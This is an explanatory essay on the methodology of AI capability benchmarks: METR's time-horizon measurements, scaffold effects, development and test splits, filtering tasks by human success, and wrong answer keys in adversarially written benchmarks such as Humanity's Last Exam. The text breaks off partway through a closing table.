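A model's score could depend a lot on whether evaluators label its failures as spurious or as tradeoffs. METR's guidelines list giving up with plenty of tokens left as spurious, but giving up on an approach too easily as a tradeoff. Kwa and colleagues found that o1 had abandoned the task too early in 16 of the 32 failed runs they examined, compared with 8 of 31 for the November 2023 version of GPT-4. If those samples were typical and evaluators counted every such run as a success, o1's score on HCAST would rise from 54% to about 77%, and GPT-4's from 30% to about 48%. No sensible evaluator would count them all, but counting even a moderate share would change the gap between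 the two models.

Evaluators could avoid much of the problem by publishing the scores from before and after they fix failures. Readers worried about danger could use the higher score, and those comparing models could use the score from before the fixes.

### How much scaffolds matter

METR built its own platform for running evaluations, Vivaria, and later moved to Inspect, which comes from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The move gave METR a chance to measure the effect of its own tools. It ran five models on its original tasks with both platforms, which came with somewhat different scaffolds and prompts.

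| Model | Horizon with Vivaria (minutes) | Horizon with Inspect (minutes) | Change | Significant difference in task scores? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | −35% | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | +5% | No |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | −17% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | +34% | No |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | −7% | No |

The significance tests compare each model's scores task by task, not its horizons. That is probably why Sonnet 4.5's large change isn't significant while o3's smaller one is. A few long tasks can move a horizon a lot without changing the average score much.

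METR took the two significant results as reasonable evidence that GPT-4o and o3 were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold. But when it then ran three of the models on its revised tasks, the differences nearly disappeared. GPT-4o's horizon was 6 minutes with Vivaria and 5 with Inspect, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 56 and 57, and o3's was 116 and 119. So some of the earlier difference may have come from luck or from tasks that METR has since repaired.

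Commercial coding agents did not change the time horizons much either. In February, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex, which the companies had optimised for their own models. When METR repeated the comparison on random resamples of its data, Claude Code beat METR's simple scaffold in 50.7% of the resamples, and Codex beat METR's more elaborate one in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

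In that study, METR looked for technical faults by reading runs from tasks where the commercial scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex, did much worse than its own. The scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks, so METR rescored them. Checking only those failures favoured the commercial scaffolds. Since they still didn't come out ahead, the one-sided check makes METR's conclusion more convincing.

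Scaffolds made a bigger difference on GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant tasks that involve things like browsing the web and reading files. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on five models. The choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy on the harder tasks by 28 points, but GPT-5.5's by only 6. The 28-point figure excludes runs affected by a software fault, and counting those runs as failures reduces it to 14. The simplest scaffold also had different tools from the other two, so not all of the effect comes from how the scaffolds organise the work.

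Starace had predicted that more capable models would be less sensitive to the scaffold, but the results contradicted this, so an evaluator can't assume that a scaffold that suits one strong model will suit another. Giving every model the same scaffold may disadvantage some of them, while giving each model its own makes the comparison depend on how much work the engineers put into each scaffold.

Gains from scaffolding can be modest on tasks that the developers haven't used. METR (2024) tested a year of its improvements to GPT-4 agents on 195 tasks that it had not used during development. Success rose from 30% to 38%, which was not statistically significant. By comparison, OpenAI's further training of the base model had added 26 points. METR had to exclude some tasks because its staff had already used them in development. The remaining tasks were not entirely independent of model results,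 because METR had kept some task families only after seeing an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo succeed at least once.

### Splitting an existing benchmark

Government evaluators now recommend, as standard practice, separating the items used for development from those used for the final score. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, calls tuning on the data used for the final results one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends that evaluators divide a benchmark into three parts with no items in common. They experiment by hand on an exploratory set of about 2 to 5 items, compare prompts and settings on a tuning set with 70 to 80% of the items, and keep the remaining 20 to 30% for the final score.

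This split leaves a small benchmark with few test items. If METR had applied it to SWAA's 66 items, the final set would have had only 13 to 20, and a score near 50% would have had a standard error of 11 to 14 points. The score would have been free of selection bias but too imprecise to be much use. METR could keep all 66 for the test by writing extra tasks for development. The network says its percentages are a rule of thumb and that a very large benchmark doesn't need such a big share for tuning.

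UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes the institute's own checklist for researchers, which covers baselines, pilot studies, leaks of test data into development, and differences between the two sets of tasks. It also covers finding and fixing egregious failures, much as METR's guidelines do for spurious ones. Researchers using it report both the techniques that worked and those that didn't, and the network similarly wants a record of every discarded setting. Such a record helps readers judge how much luck could have gone into the winning setup, because a prompt that beat two hundred others is more likely to have won by chance than one that beat two.

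METR's guidelines require reading every failed run, which is harder now that evaluations are so large. UK AISI's *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts* (2025) mentions thousands of transcripts. The network suggests using language models to scan for problems such as cheating, and comparing their findings with human judgements on a representative sample.

Outsiders may have to rely on an AI company's own account of how it elicited its model's abilities. METR's report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max says that METR based its risk assessment partly on what OpenAI told it about elicitation, along with METR's own test results and the model's reasoning traces. A company's statement that it tried hard to bring out the model's abilities would be more useful if the company also reported separate development and test scores.

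### Measured gaps between development and test scores

Some of the clearest measurements come from automatic prompt optimisation, in which a program repeatedly rewrites a prompt to improve a model's score. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) reports 95.3% accuracy when the optimiser received test examples as feedback and 73.4% when it didn't. That 22-point gap is bigger than the bias in the 20-prompt example, but the cheating was also worse, because an optimiser that sees the test examples can write hints for them into the prompt, whereas the engineer only chose among prompts she already had.

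Gaps are smaller when the test set stays separate. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) describes choosing a prompt on 24 tasks and then testing it on 500 others. The average score on the new tasks rose from 0.702 to 0.781, a smaller gain than on the original 24. The paper attributes the shortfall to choosing on a small sample with a noisy automatic judge, which is the same problem as picking the luckiest of 20 prompts.

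Scores can also vary on the same tasks. In *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026), an AI agent improving prompts reran its best one on the same validation set, and the score fell by 4.2 points. In another run, the agent submitted a prompt it hadn't validated, which scored 52.0% on the test set, while the prompt with the best validation score got 49.3%. The paper suggests that the agent's accumulated understanding was a better guide than the validation scores. However, the test set had only 150 examples, so the difference is four answers and could easily be chance.

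Overfitting doesn't always show up. *Simplicity is Enough* (2026) used a method that keeps the prompt with the highest training score, and found no systematic evidence of overfitting on separate test items. The public benchmarks in that study had plenty of labelled examples, which makes a prompt less likely to score well by luck. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) warns that the risk of overfitting is greatest when examples are scarce, as they usually are for tasks that take a professional all day.

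METR's warning sign can appear even when nothing is wrong. In the 20-prompt example, the development score is about 11.5 points above the test score, although the engineer has done everything right and the test score is unbiased. With 66 items in each set, two scores can also easily differ by 9 points by chance, or because one set is harder. A gap is a reason to read the transcripts and try a simpler agent, but it doesn't prove that anything is wrong with the test score.

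### When the two sets are too similar

Similar scores on the development and test tasks can also be misleading. HCAST has a family of crossword tasks that includes making a 3×3 puzzle and a 5×5 one. If an engineer develops a prompt on the first and tests it on the second, advice about checking where words cross could raise both scores. That would be weak evidence that the prompt helps with anything besides crosswords.

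*TextReg* (2026) describes this as a form of overfitting in which a prompt still works on new items from the same source but does worse on harder or somewhat different tasks. Such prompts often grow longer and collect narrow instructions based on particular examples. A reviewer can look for these instructions without running a model. For example, an instruction to "check for clock changes" in a supposedly general prompt would strongly suggest that someone had developed it on payroll tasks.

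Evaluators can reduce the problem by putting whole families of tasks in one set or the other. *Reflective Prompt Optimization* did something similar, using test tasks that shared no topics with anything the optimiser had been given. But models tend to pass or fail similar tasks together, so a test made of whole families provides less information than the same number of unrelated tasks. Kwa and colleagues used 97 HCAST tasks from 46 families, so a final set with 20 to 30% of the families would contain only 9 to 14.

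Even different task families can share their authors' habits. The instructions may always be complete, the important files may always be in the same folder, and the scoring program may always accept the same format. A scaffold can come to depend on these conventions even if no task appears in both sets. METR saw a mismatch of this kind when it tried Codex, which people mostly use interactively. GPT-5 ended many runs by offering to do more work, although there was no user to respond. An engineer who had developed and tested Codex only in conversations with users would have had no reason to notice this problem.

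A test set written by another organisation would expose some of these habits. So would adding a few new tasks for each evaluation, because evaluators also learn about the test. People who read a thousand test transcripts for one model and then build the scaffold for the next already know where models go wrong, even if they never run the new scaffold on a test task during development.

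## Removing tasks that human testers fail

Benchmark authors who don't look at model attempts still need a way to find bad questions. Kwa and colleagues had METR employees try the 71 draft SWAA tasks and dropped every task that more than one person failed, which left 66. This filtering used no model output, so the researchers remained as blind to model performance as before.

The employees worked in a custom web app, because METR's usual setup adds seconds or even tens of seconds to each attempt and some SWAA tasks take less than two seconds. METR collected four attempts at each multiple-choice task and allowed only one answer per attempt, to prevent repeated guessing. It collected three attempts at each fill-in task, where people could keep trying until they found the answer or chose to skip. People could therefore fail a fill-in task only by skipping it, which made the rule more lenient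 for those tasks.

A mechanical rule for removing tasks is a useful safeguard in a small team. Amy Deng of METR created most of the SWAA tasks and collected both the human and AI results on them. If she had judged case by case which tasks were unfair, knowing the AI results could have influenced her. Removing tasks based on the number of human failures leaves much less room for that influence, as long as the team sets the limit on failures before running any models.

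Faulty easy tasks can also distort the time horizons of the best models. When METR fits its curve, it assumes that a model with a horizon of several hours almost never fails a task that takes seconds. Such failures flatten the curve, which tends to lengthen the 50% horizon. METR tested this on Claude Opus 4.6 by changing all its results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled.

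### How many tasks survive

Suppose a fraction p of suitable people would answer a multiple-choice task correctly, and four of them try it independently. The task survives SWAA's rule if all four succeed or exactly one fails:

P(survives) = p⁴ + 4p³(1 − p)

The second term has a 4 because any of the four people could be the one who fails. At p = 0.7, the formula gives 0.24 + 0.41, or 65%. The table compares this rule with a looser one that keeps a task if at least one person succeeds.

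| Human success rate | Chance of surviving SWAA's rule | Chance that at least one of four people succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | Over 99% |
| 70% | 65% | 99% |
| 50% | 31% | 94% |
| 25% (guessing among four answers) | 5% | 68% |

SWAA's rule is good at removing faulty tasks. If a question makes no sense and everyone has to guess, it has only a 5% chance of being kept. If the author has marked the wrong answer as correct, nearly all competent people will fail the task, and the rule will almost certainly remove it. But the rule also removes about a third of the tasks that 70% of people can do, and many of those may be fair.

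METR used something closer to the looser rule for its longer tasks. Kwa and colleagues report that someone completed each task at least once, though sometimes this was a staff member or a person working under different conditions from the official baseliners. This rule would be a poor check on multiple-choice questions, because 68% of the meaningless ones would pass by luck. But a person is very unlikely to repair a payroll script by luck, so one success is good evidence that the task is possible.

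### The effect on human scores

Suppose authors write 300 multiple-choice questions. People have a 90% chance of answering each of the first hundred correctly, a 70% chance on the next hundred and a 50% chance on the rest, so the average human score is 70%. The authors then apply SWAA's rule with four testers per question.

| Human success rate | Questions written | Questions kept | Score of the original testers on the kept questions | Score of new people on the kept questions |
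|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 95 | 92% | 90% |
| 70% | 100 | 65 | 84% | 70% |
| 50% | 100 | 31 | 80% | 50% |
| All | 300 | 191 | 88% | 77% |

The 88% is too high because the rule favors questions whose testers got lucky, just as picking the highest-scoring of 20 equally good prompts favors a lucky prompt. A question with a 50% success rate survives only if at least three of its four testers happen to get it right, so its recorded score is at least 75%. New testers, whose answers did not affect which questions were kept, would score 77% on the surviving questions. That is still higher than the 70% they would score on all 300, because the rule removed more of the hard questions.

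If a model also gets 70% on the original questions, and its failures are unrelated to what people find hard, it will still get 70% on the 191 that remain. It matched people before the filter, but now it trails new people by 7 points and the original testers by 18. In practice, models and people often fail the same questions, so the model's score would probably rise too and the gap would be smaller.

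The effect on SWAA was smaller because only 5 of the 71 draft tasks were dropped. METR's staff succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts, or 95%. If all those attempts were on the 66 surviving tasks, the success rate on all 71 drafts must have been between 88% and 91%, because each dropped task had at least two failures. METR's time horizons depend on how long people took, not how often they succeeded, so this inflation doesn't affect them directly. It would mislead anyone who compared GPT-2's 40% with a human score of 95%.

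### Tasks that are harder for people than for models

A human filter also changes which skills a benchmark tests. An author might ask which of four port numbers a certain database uses by default. Many good programmers would have to look it up, so the question would probably fail SWAA's rule, but a model trained on thousands of manuals might well know the answer. A question about counting letters, which people find easy and models have often got wrong, would pass. The filter therefore tends to favour people over models, even though nobody has looked at a model's answers.

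Kwa and colleagues found a surprisingly large difference between how hard one of their longer tasks was for humans and for AI. The task was to find a fact in a document that the instructions called the "AR report". The researchers made a messier version in which the files and folders had meaningless names and the instructions no longer mentioned the report. Human testers took 53 minutes instead of 24, but OpenAI's o1 succeeded 50% of the time instead of 34%. In the original version, o1 often searched for "AR report", found nothing because the file was called "ARA report", and guessed. In the messier version, it had no name to search for and looked more widely.

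Dropping five tasks could not have changed SWAA's results much. GPT-2 passed 40% of the 66 remaining tasks. Its score on all 71 drafts would have been 44% if it had passed the five dropped tasks and 37% if it had failed them. METR could find the actual figure by running GPT-2 on those five tasks.

### Selection by experts and non-experts

GPQA, a benchmark of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, is an earlier example of selection on human results. Its authors wanted questions that people couldn't answer just by searching the web. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), which uses the benchmark, reports that experts scored 65%, or 74% after discounting questions that they later identified as flawed. Skilled non-experts scored 34%, although they had unrestricted web access and spent more than 30 minutes per question on average.

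AI researchers often use a subset called GPQA Diamond, the 198 questions that both expert testers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. The original experts' score on Diamond is 100% by definition, so it is useless as a human baseline.

To see how far new experts might fall short of 100%, suppose that experts have a 90% chance of correctly answering each question in half of the original set and a 40% chance in the other half, for an average of 65%. Two experts would both be right on 81% of the questions in the easier half and 16% in the harder half. New experts would average about 82% on the questions that both had answered correctly. Requiring most non-experts to fail also lowers the non-experts' recorded score, so both requirements exaggerate the gap between the two groups in Diamond.

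This selection could also affect models' scores. GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark came out, and its lucky or unlucky guesses had not influenced which questions were kept. But the filter had removed questions that non-experts could answer with a search engine, and a model with wide but shallow knowledge might have done well on those.

### Timing only the people who succeed

For HCAST, METR hired outside professionals and paid them bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other baseliners. Kwa and colleagues count 286 usable successes from about 460 attempts, or 62%. (They also give a combined total of 558 attempts for HCAST and RE-Bench.) On longer tasks, the success rate was often below 50%. METR did not use failed attempts in its measured task lengths.

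METR left out failed attempts partly because it would have needed far more attempts to work out how the chance of success on each task rises with time. It also wanted to exclude failures that had little relevance to AI. Some people lacked the right expertise, and others may have got bored or been interrupted. The bonuses also encouraged people to make a quick guess or give up early so they could move on to a task where they expected to earn more.

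But ignoring failures tends to make tasks look shorter than they are. In the payroll example, the three successful times gave a length of 40 minutes. Suppose the fourth person gave up after 90 minutes. Including that time would raise the length to 49 minutes even if they had been about to finish, and the length would be higher if they had needed longer.

The error can be much larger on long tasks because METR's baseliners generally stopped after eight hours. The HCAST contributor abstractapplic gives the example of one task that takes people 1 to 10 hours and another that takes 1 to 100, with every time in the range equally likely. On both tasks, the people who finish within eight hours would have a geometric mean time of about 4 hours. Without the time limit, the means would be about 5 and 39 hours. Counting the failures would show that the tasks differ, since 78% of people would finish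 the shorter task within the limit but only 7% the longer one.

Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this bias. They think the recorded lengths of the longer tasks may be too short, in which case METR is understating both the models' horizons and their rate of improvement.

METR mentions survival analysis as an alternative. This method treats a person who gives up after two hours as evidence that the task would take them more than two hours. Someone who leaves after five minutes for an unrelated reason then has little influence on the result. ErnestScribbler estimates that accounting for failures raises the horizons by 28 to 47%, which gives a rough idea of how much METR's choice might affect them.

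But standard survival analysis assumes that people who quit would have needed about as long as those still working at that point. If they quit because they realise they can't do the task, the method will still underestimate how long the task takes.

The choice of baseliners can matter even more than the treatment of failures. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real issues from one of METR's code repositories and found that the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the repository's maintainers. One issue took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The few models METR tested did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, and worse than the maintainers' times predicted. A time horizon based on contractors' times is therefore a poor guide to whether a model can replace somebody who already knows the code.

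### A time horizon for people

METR can also fit its curve to the successes and failures of its human baseliners to get their time horizon. Because METR paid them for up to eight hours per task, Kwa and colleagues expected a human horizon of around eight hours. They measured about 90 minutes, less than the 110 minutes they report for OpenAI's o3. They consider the human figure artificially low because so many failures seemed to result from the payment scheme.

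*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a forum post, argues that even weak human data make a better comparison than a fixed 50% success rate, which people may not reach on long tasks either. It proposes measuring the longest task on which a model is more reliable than METR's baseliners. If the people have horizon h₁ and slope β₁, and the model has horizon h₂ and slope β₂, METR's formula implies that their curves cross at a task length t where

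log t = (β₂ log h₂ − β₁ log h₁) / (β₂ − β₁)

GPT-5's success curve crossed the human curve at 4.5 hours, about twice the model's 50% horizon at the time. The human success rate is 50% at 1.5 hours and 22% at 16 hours, which implies that people complete only a little over a third of 4.5-hour tasks. GPT-5 could therefore match people at that length while failing most of its attempts.

The measure breaks down when the two slopes are almost equal, because the denominator is then close to zero. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a LessWrong post, reports that figure for Claude Opus 4.5, which is more than 800,000 years. A commenter there calculates that the horizon would be 35.9 minutes if well-motivated people did about twice as well on METR's longest tasks.

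The proposal has some merit, since nobody has shown that people can complete half of all month-long tasks of the kind METR's trend implies. But METR's record of human failures is far too weak to support a measure that can change by a factor of 12 billion. The post's forecast of when models will overtake people at every task length is steadier, since raising human success on 16-hour tasks from 22% to 80% delays that date by only about seven months. That forecast still extends the human curve well beyond any task that METR's baseliners attempted.

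### Tasks without a measured human time

METR doesn't automatically drop a long task when no human tester completes it. In the 2025 study, it kept 21 HCAST tasks that had only a researcher's estimate of their length.

abstractapplic distrusted these estimates and reran the analysis without them, which amounts to applying a strict human filter to HCAST. The trend barely changed. It still pointed to AI doing month-long tasks before 2030, or before 2028 if the analysis used only models since GPT-4o. abstractapplic suggested that METR might have been good at correcting its estimates, or that models had failed most of these tasks anyway. If a model with a one-hour horizon fails a task, it makes little difference to the curve whether METR rated the task at 10 hours or 20. abstractapplic warned that errors in the estimates could start to matter once models began passing such tasks.

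METR replied mainly to abstractapplic's separate analysis of task privacy. Thomas Kwa addressed the estimates, writing that he wished every task had a human baseline, but METR had already spent more than $150,000 on baselining.

In METR's January note, Kwa added that even errors related to task length would not change the doubling time much, because the task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000. For example, if METR rated five-hour tasks at ten hours but rated one-minute tasks correctly, growth in the best horizon from one minute to five hours would look like growth from one minute to ten hours. METR would count 9.2 doublings instead of 8.2, so the true doubling time would be only 12% longer than its estimate.

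His colleague Tom Cunningham pointed out that such errors could still distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. If the horizon starts at one hour, the same mistake makes 2.3 doublings look like 3.3, so the true doubling time is 43% longer than the estimate.

METR later found that 80% of individual human baseline attempts were within about a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates were within a factor of 4. By METR's model, averaging the payroll task's three successful times would narrow the range to a factor of about 1.8, so its true length would probably be between 22 and 71 minutes.

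Noise in the recorded task times biases the top of the scale, because exceptionally long times are more likely to be overestimates than underestimates. METR's rough correction lowers the 50% horizons of the most advanced models by about 30%, but METR could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

Ignoring failures makes horizons too short, and this bias works in the opposite direction. Overestimation probably matters more for the best recent models, because most of the longest tasks have only estimated times. But METR based some estimates on successful attempts at similar tasks, so those estimates may share some of the bias from ignoring failures.

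Removing every estimated task is no longer a practical way to avoid the problem. It would leave METR's January 2026 suite with only five tasks of eight hours or more, which would make it hard to tell the best models apart.

### Better ways to use human testers

Organisers who want to compare people with models should use one group of people to filter the tasks and another to measure the human score. This would take little time for SWAA, since a new person could answer all 66 tasks in a few minutes, but much more for long tasks. METR's existing baselines, more than 800 in all, took 2,529 hours.

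If organisers can't afford new testers, they can reuse the existing attempts. With four testers per task, they can decide whether to count a task towards one tester's score by looking only at how the other three did, then repeat this for each tester. A lucky guess then couldn't help keep a task in the guesser's own score. Each tester would be scored on a slightly different set of tasks, and those tasks would still be easier for people than the original drafts.

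Organisers could avoid removing fair but difficult tasks by showing testers the official answer after they fail and asking whether they made a mistake or the question was faulty. GPQA's experts identified flawed questions in much this way. Testers may be reluctant to admit mistakes, so a colleague who hasn't seen any model results should decide disputed cases. SWAA could then have kept any of its five dropped tasks that turned out to be fair but difficult.

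Organisers should also report what they dropped. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR published how many tasks it had removed and the general reasons, which is a good start. For a human filter, it would help to report how often people failed each dropped task and why. Once the selection is final, organisers can also run models on the dropped tasks and publish scores with and without them. If models pass most of the tasks that people failed, readers will know that the filter has made models look weaker relative to people.

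On long tasks, organisers need to know when and why each person stopped. Someone who gets stuck after seven hours provides much better evidence about a task's length than someone who leaves after 20 minutes for a better-paid task. METR already records its baseliners' screens and audio to prevent cheating, so it may be able to go back and classify many of the failures by when and why they happened.

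## Writing items with model answers in view

METR kept models away from SWAA's authors. Other benchmark makers do the opposite and ask the author to write questions that a model gets wrong. This adversary model answers each question within seconds. If the answer is right, the author changes the question or tries another, and she can submit a question only after the model has failed it.

### Why authors write against a model

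Questions written without this check soon become too easy. Leading models already scored over 90% on MMLU, a popular test of academic knowledge, by the time the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), the best-known benchmark written with the check, collected their questions. When every strong model scores nearly full marks, a benchmark does little to show which is best.

Suppose that two strong models always answer 90% of an ordinary set of questions correctly. On the remaining 10%, which are difficult, one model scores 80% and the other 60%, so their totals are 98% and 96%. With 500 questions, that 2-point gap is less than twice its standard error, so a reader can't be confident that the first model is better. If all 500 questions were difficult, the gap would be 20 points, or seven times its standard error. It would take about 7,250 ordinary questions to separate the models that clearly.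 When each question takes a specialist several hours, it makes sense to discard the easy ones early.

But this argument assumes that the questions a model fails are difficult. A model can also fail because the author has found a quirk of that model, or because the official answer is wrong.

### ANLI and AdversarialQA

In Adversarial NLI (ANLI), a language benchmark from 2020, each item has a passage and a statement, and the model must decide whether the passage supports the statement, contradicts it or leaves it open. Paid online workers wrote the items in three rounds, each time trying to fool a particular model, called the adversary. The adversary was BERT-Large, an early language model from Google, in the first round and RoBERTa-large, a stronger model from Facebook, in the other two. Before the second and third rounds, the researchers trained the adversary on the items from earlier rounds.

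AdversarialQA asks questions about a passage. Its workers wrote three separate sets, one against each of three models: BiDAF, BERT-Large and RoBERTa-large.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested a range of models on both benchmarks. They trained each on ordinary data for the task, then compared its scores on ordinary and adversarial questions. The adversarial questions were harder for all the models, and sets written against stronger adversaries were generally harder still. On ANLI's first round, about half the models did no better than guessing. On the second and third rounds, only the largest versions of DeBERTa, a newer model, clearly beat chance.

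RoBERTa-large scored markedly below chance on the two rounds written against it. Guessing randomly among the three labels would get about a third of the items right. RoBERTa-large scored lower than that because the workers had collected items it consistently got wrong.

If Phang and colleagues had retested the exact adversary, it would have scored close to zero, since the workers were looking for items it failed. They instead tested a version with the same base model but different training data, and it still made many of the same mistakes. A company's new model could therefore be at a disadvantage, even if the workers had never seen it, if an older model in the same line had served as the adversary.

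Writing against a model caused two of the harms described earlier. It lowered all the scores, as intended, but it also distorted the ranking by lowering one model's score more than the others'. The evidence for the second effect is thin. Only BERT-Large and RoBERTa-large were both adversaries and test subjects, and Phang and colleagues decline to draw strong conclusions from two models. Their comparison also can't show how the same workers would have written without an adversary, which would take an experiment that randomly assigned writers to work with or without one.

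### How Humanity's Last Exam collected its questions

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company, organised HLE on a much larger scale. Its 2,500 public questions cover more than a hundred subjects and came from almost 1,000 contributors, most of them professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees. About three-quarters of the questions require a short exact answer, and the rest are multiple choice.

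*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the organisers' paper in *Nature*, describes the check that every question had to pass before submission. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted each question, and OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview also attempted those without an image. An exact-answer question passed only if every model that attempted it answered incorrectly. A multiple-choice question could pass even if one model answered correctly, because that might be a lucky guess.

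The organisers also encouraged authors to adjust questions in response to the models' answers. If a model reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, the author could, for example, add more answer choices to make a correct guess less likely. This is reasonable, but the organisers did not similarly encourage authors to adjust questions when a model reasoned well but made a mistake at the end.

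The 50 best questions earned $5,000 each, the next 500 earned $500 each, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author of the paper. These rewards gave contributors good reason to keep trying, and their more than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed.

The questions then went through two rounds of human review. In the first, one to three reviewers with graduate degrees commented on each question and helped its author improve it. In the second, organisers and trained experts approved the best questions. This process reduced the 13,000 submissions to about 6,000 candidates. The organisers took the 2,500 public questions and a private set from these candidates. They keep the private set to check whether developers have fitted their models to the public questions.

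Reviewers for *Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE) concentrated on whether questions followed the guidelines. They did not have to verify a question writer's full solution if that would take more than five minutes (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, preprint). Few people can check an original graduate-level problem in five minutes, so HLE depended heavily on question writers getting their own answers right.

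In the first results, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. All four had taken part in the check, so these scores mostly measure how often a model correctly answers a question on a second attempt after failing the first. The organisers acknowledge that the low scores are partly by design and that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress.

"Humanity's Last Exam" says that its benchmark, HLE, reveals a marked gap between models and human experts, but its table of scores contains only models. Each question comes from one specialist's field, and no one person could answer more than a small part of the exam. HLE is made of questions that models fail, so models will score low on it. Without human scores, it can't show how far they are behind people.

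### How a wrong answer beats a model

Every benchmark has some questions whose official answer is wrong. They become much more common when authors write questions to make a model fail. When a capable model answers one of them correctly, the software marks the answer wrong, and the author thinks the question has stumped the model.

Suppose authors write 100 draft questions, 5 of which have wrong answer keys. The adversary solves 80% of the 95 sound drafts, which removes 76 and leaves 19. It is marked wrong on all 5 drafts with wrong keys, so those survive too. Filtering therefore raises the share of questions with wrong keys from 5% to 21% (5 of 24).

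In general, if a fraction w of the drafts have wrong keys and the model solves a fraction a of the sound ones, the share of wrong keys among the survivors is

w / (w + (1 − w)(1 − a))

With w fixed at 5%, the result depends on how good the adversary is:

| Sound drafts the adversary solves | Surviving questions with wrong keys |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 80% | 21% |
| 90% | 34% |
| 95% | 51% |

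A stronger model filters out more of the sound questions but leaves in those with wrong answer keys. A new exam written against today's best models under HLE's rules would therefore have more wrong keys than HLE, unless its authors or reviewers were more careful.

The formula assumes that a model never gives the official answer to a question with a wrong key. A model with the same misconception as the author will sometimes give that answer, and the check then removes the bad question. Similarly, an unclear question stays in the benchmark if its wording has two reasonable meanings and the model's answer fits the one the author didn't intend.

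HLE's figures suggest that a low error rate among drafts could leave wrong answer keys in a much larger share of the questions that passed the check. If all 70,000 attempts had been separate drafts, about 19% would have passed. An error rate of 3% among the drafts would then put wrong keys in about 16% of those that passed, and a rate of 5% would put them in 27%. This is only a rough guide, because some attempts must have been new versions of the same question, and later reviews removed some errors.

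This can happen even when an author is honest. When a model disagrees with her, she has a good reason to check her answer again, but she also stands to gain up to $5,000 and co-authorship of a *Nature* paper if the model is wrong. Adding a twist to defeat the model also gives her another chance to make a mistake.

One HLE question concerned speculative decoding, a technique in which a fast model proposes the next words and a second model accepts or rejects them. The author asked how often the second model would accept the proposals if the same model did both jobs. The official answer was less than 100% of the time, because graphics chips can produce slightly different numbers when they do the same calculation in two ways. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by a team at Alibaba, changed the answer to exactly 100%, which is what the theory implies. Under the original answer,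 a model that understood the algorithm and answered 100% would have counted as failing the question.

The best remedy is to ask another expert to solve each surviving question without seeing the answer key. If this caught four of the five wrong keys in the example and removed no sound questions, the share of wrong keys would fall from 21% to 5%. The second expert would have only 24 questions to solve instead of 100, although those would be the slowest to solve.

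### How many of HLE's answers are wrong

In July 2025, FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for scientists, published an audit of HLE's chemistry and biology questions. FutureHouse concluded that published evidence conflicts with 29% of the answers, plus or minus 3.7 percentage points. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* notes that FutureHouse used human reviewers and AI analysis.

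Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that independent experts and FutureHouse's literature-searching agent Crow checked 321 of the exam's questions, all without images, and found about 50% of the answers supported and about 20% dependent on interpretation. FutureHouse attributed the errors to the incentive to stump models, and Ríos also attributes them to the rule for selecting questions.

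HLE's organisers responded by reviewing a set of biology, chemistry and health questions themselves. Experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers when several of them reviewed each question and its author could reply. The figure rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's, when one dissenting expert was enough to count a question as faulty.

The organisers argue that a single reviewer can easily miss evidence for the official answer, such as a decades-old paper. Some questions draw on an author's unpublished laboratory experience, which an agent that searches the literature can't confirm. Some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible option on the list, which may differ from the best answer overall. These are fair objections to treating 29% as a count of wrong answers. However, a question that a qualified expert can't confirm is also a poor test of a model, which has no access to the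 author's unpublished laboratory experience.

The organisers estimate a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole public set. They had students from leading US universities fully solve a sample of questions, removed or revised questions with similar problems, then repeated the audit on a new sample. Each round covered 200 questions according to the *Nature* paper, but 300 according to Phan and colleagues.

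Two later papers checked physics questions and got very different results. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a close review of 99 multi-step reasoning questions, 16 of which had official answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had specialists examine the 98 of 202 questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol failed on every attempt. They attributed 86 of the failures to the benchmark, 4 to the automatic grader and only 8 to the model.

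| Who checked | Questions covered | What counted against a question | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE's organisers | A sample from all subjects | Experts disagreed with the answer | 15.4% |
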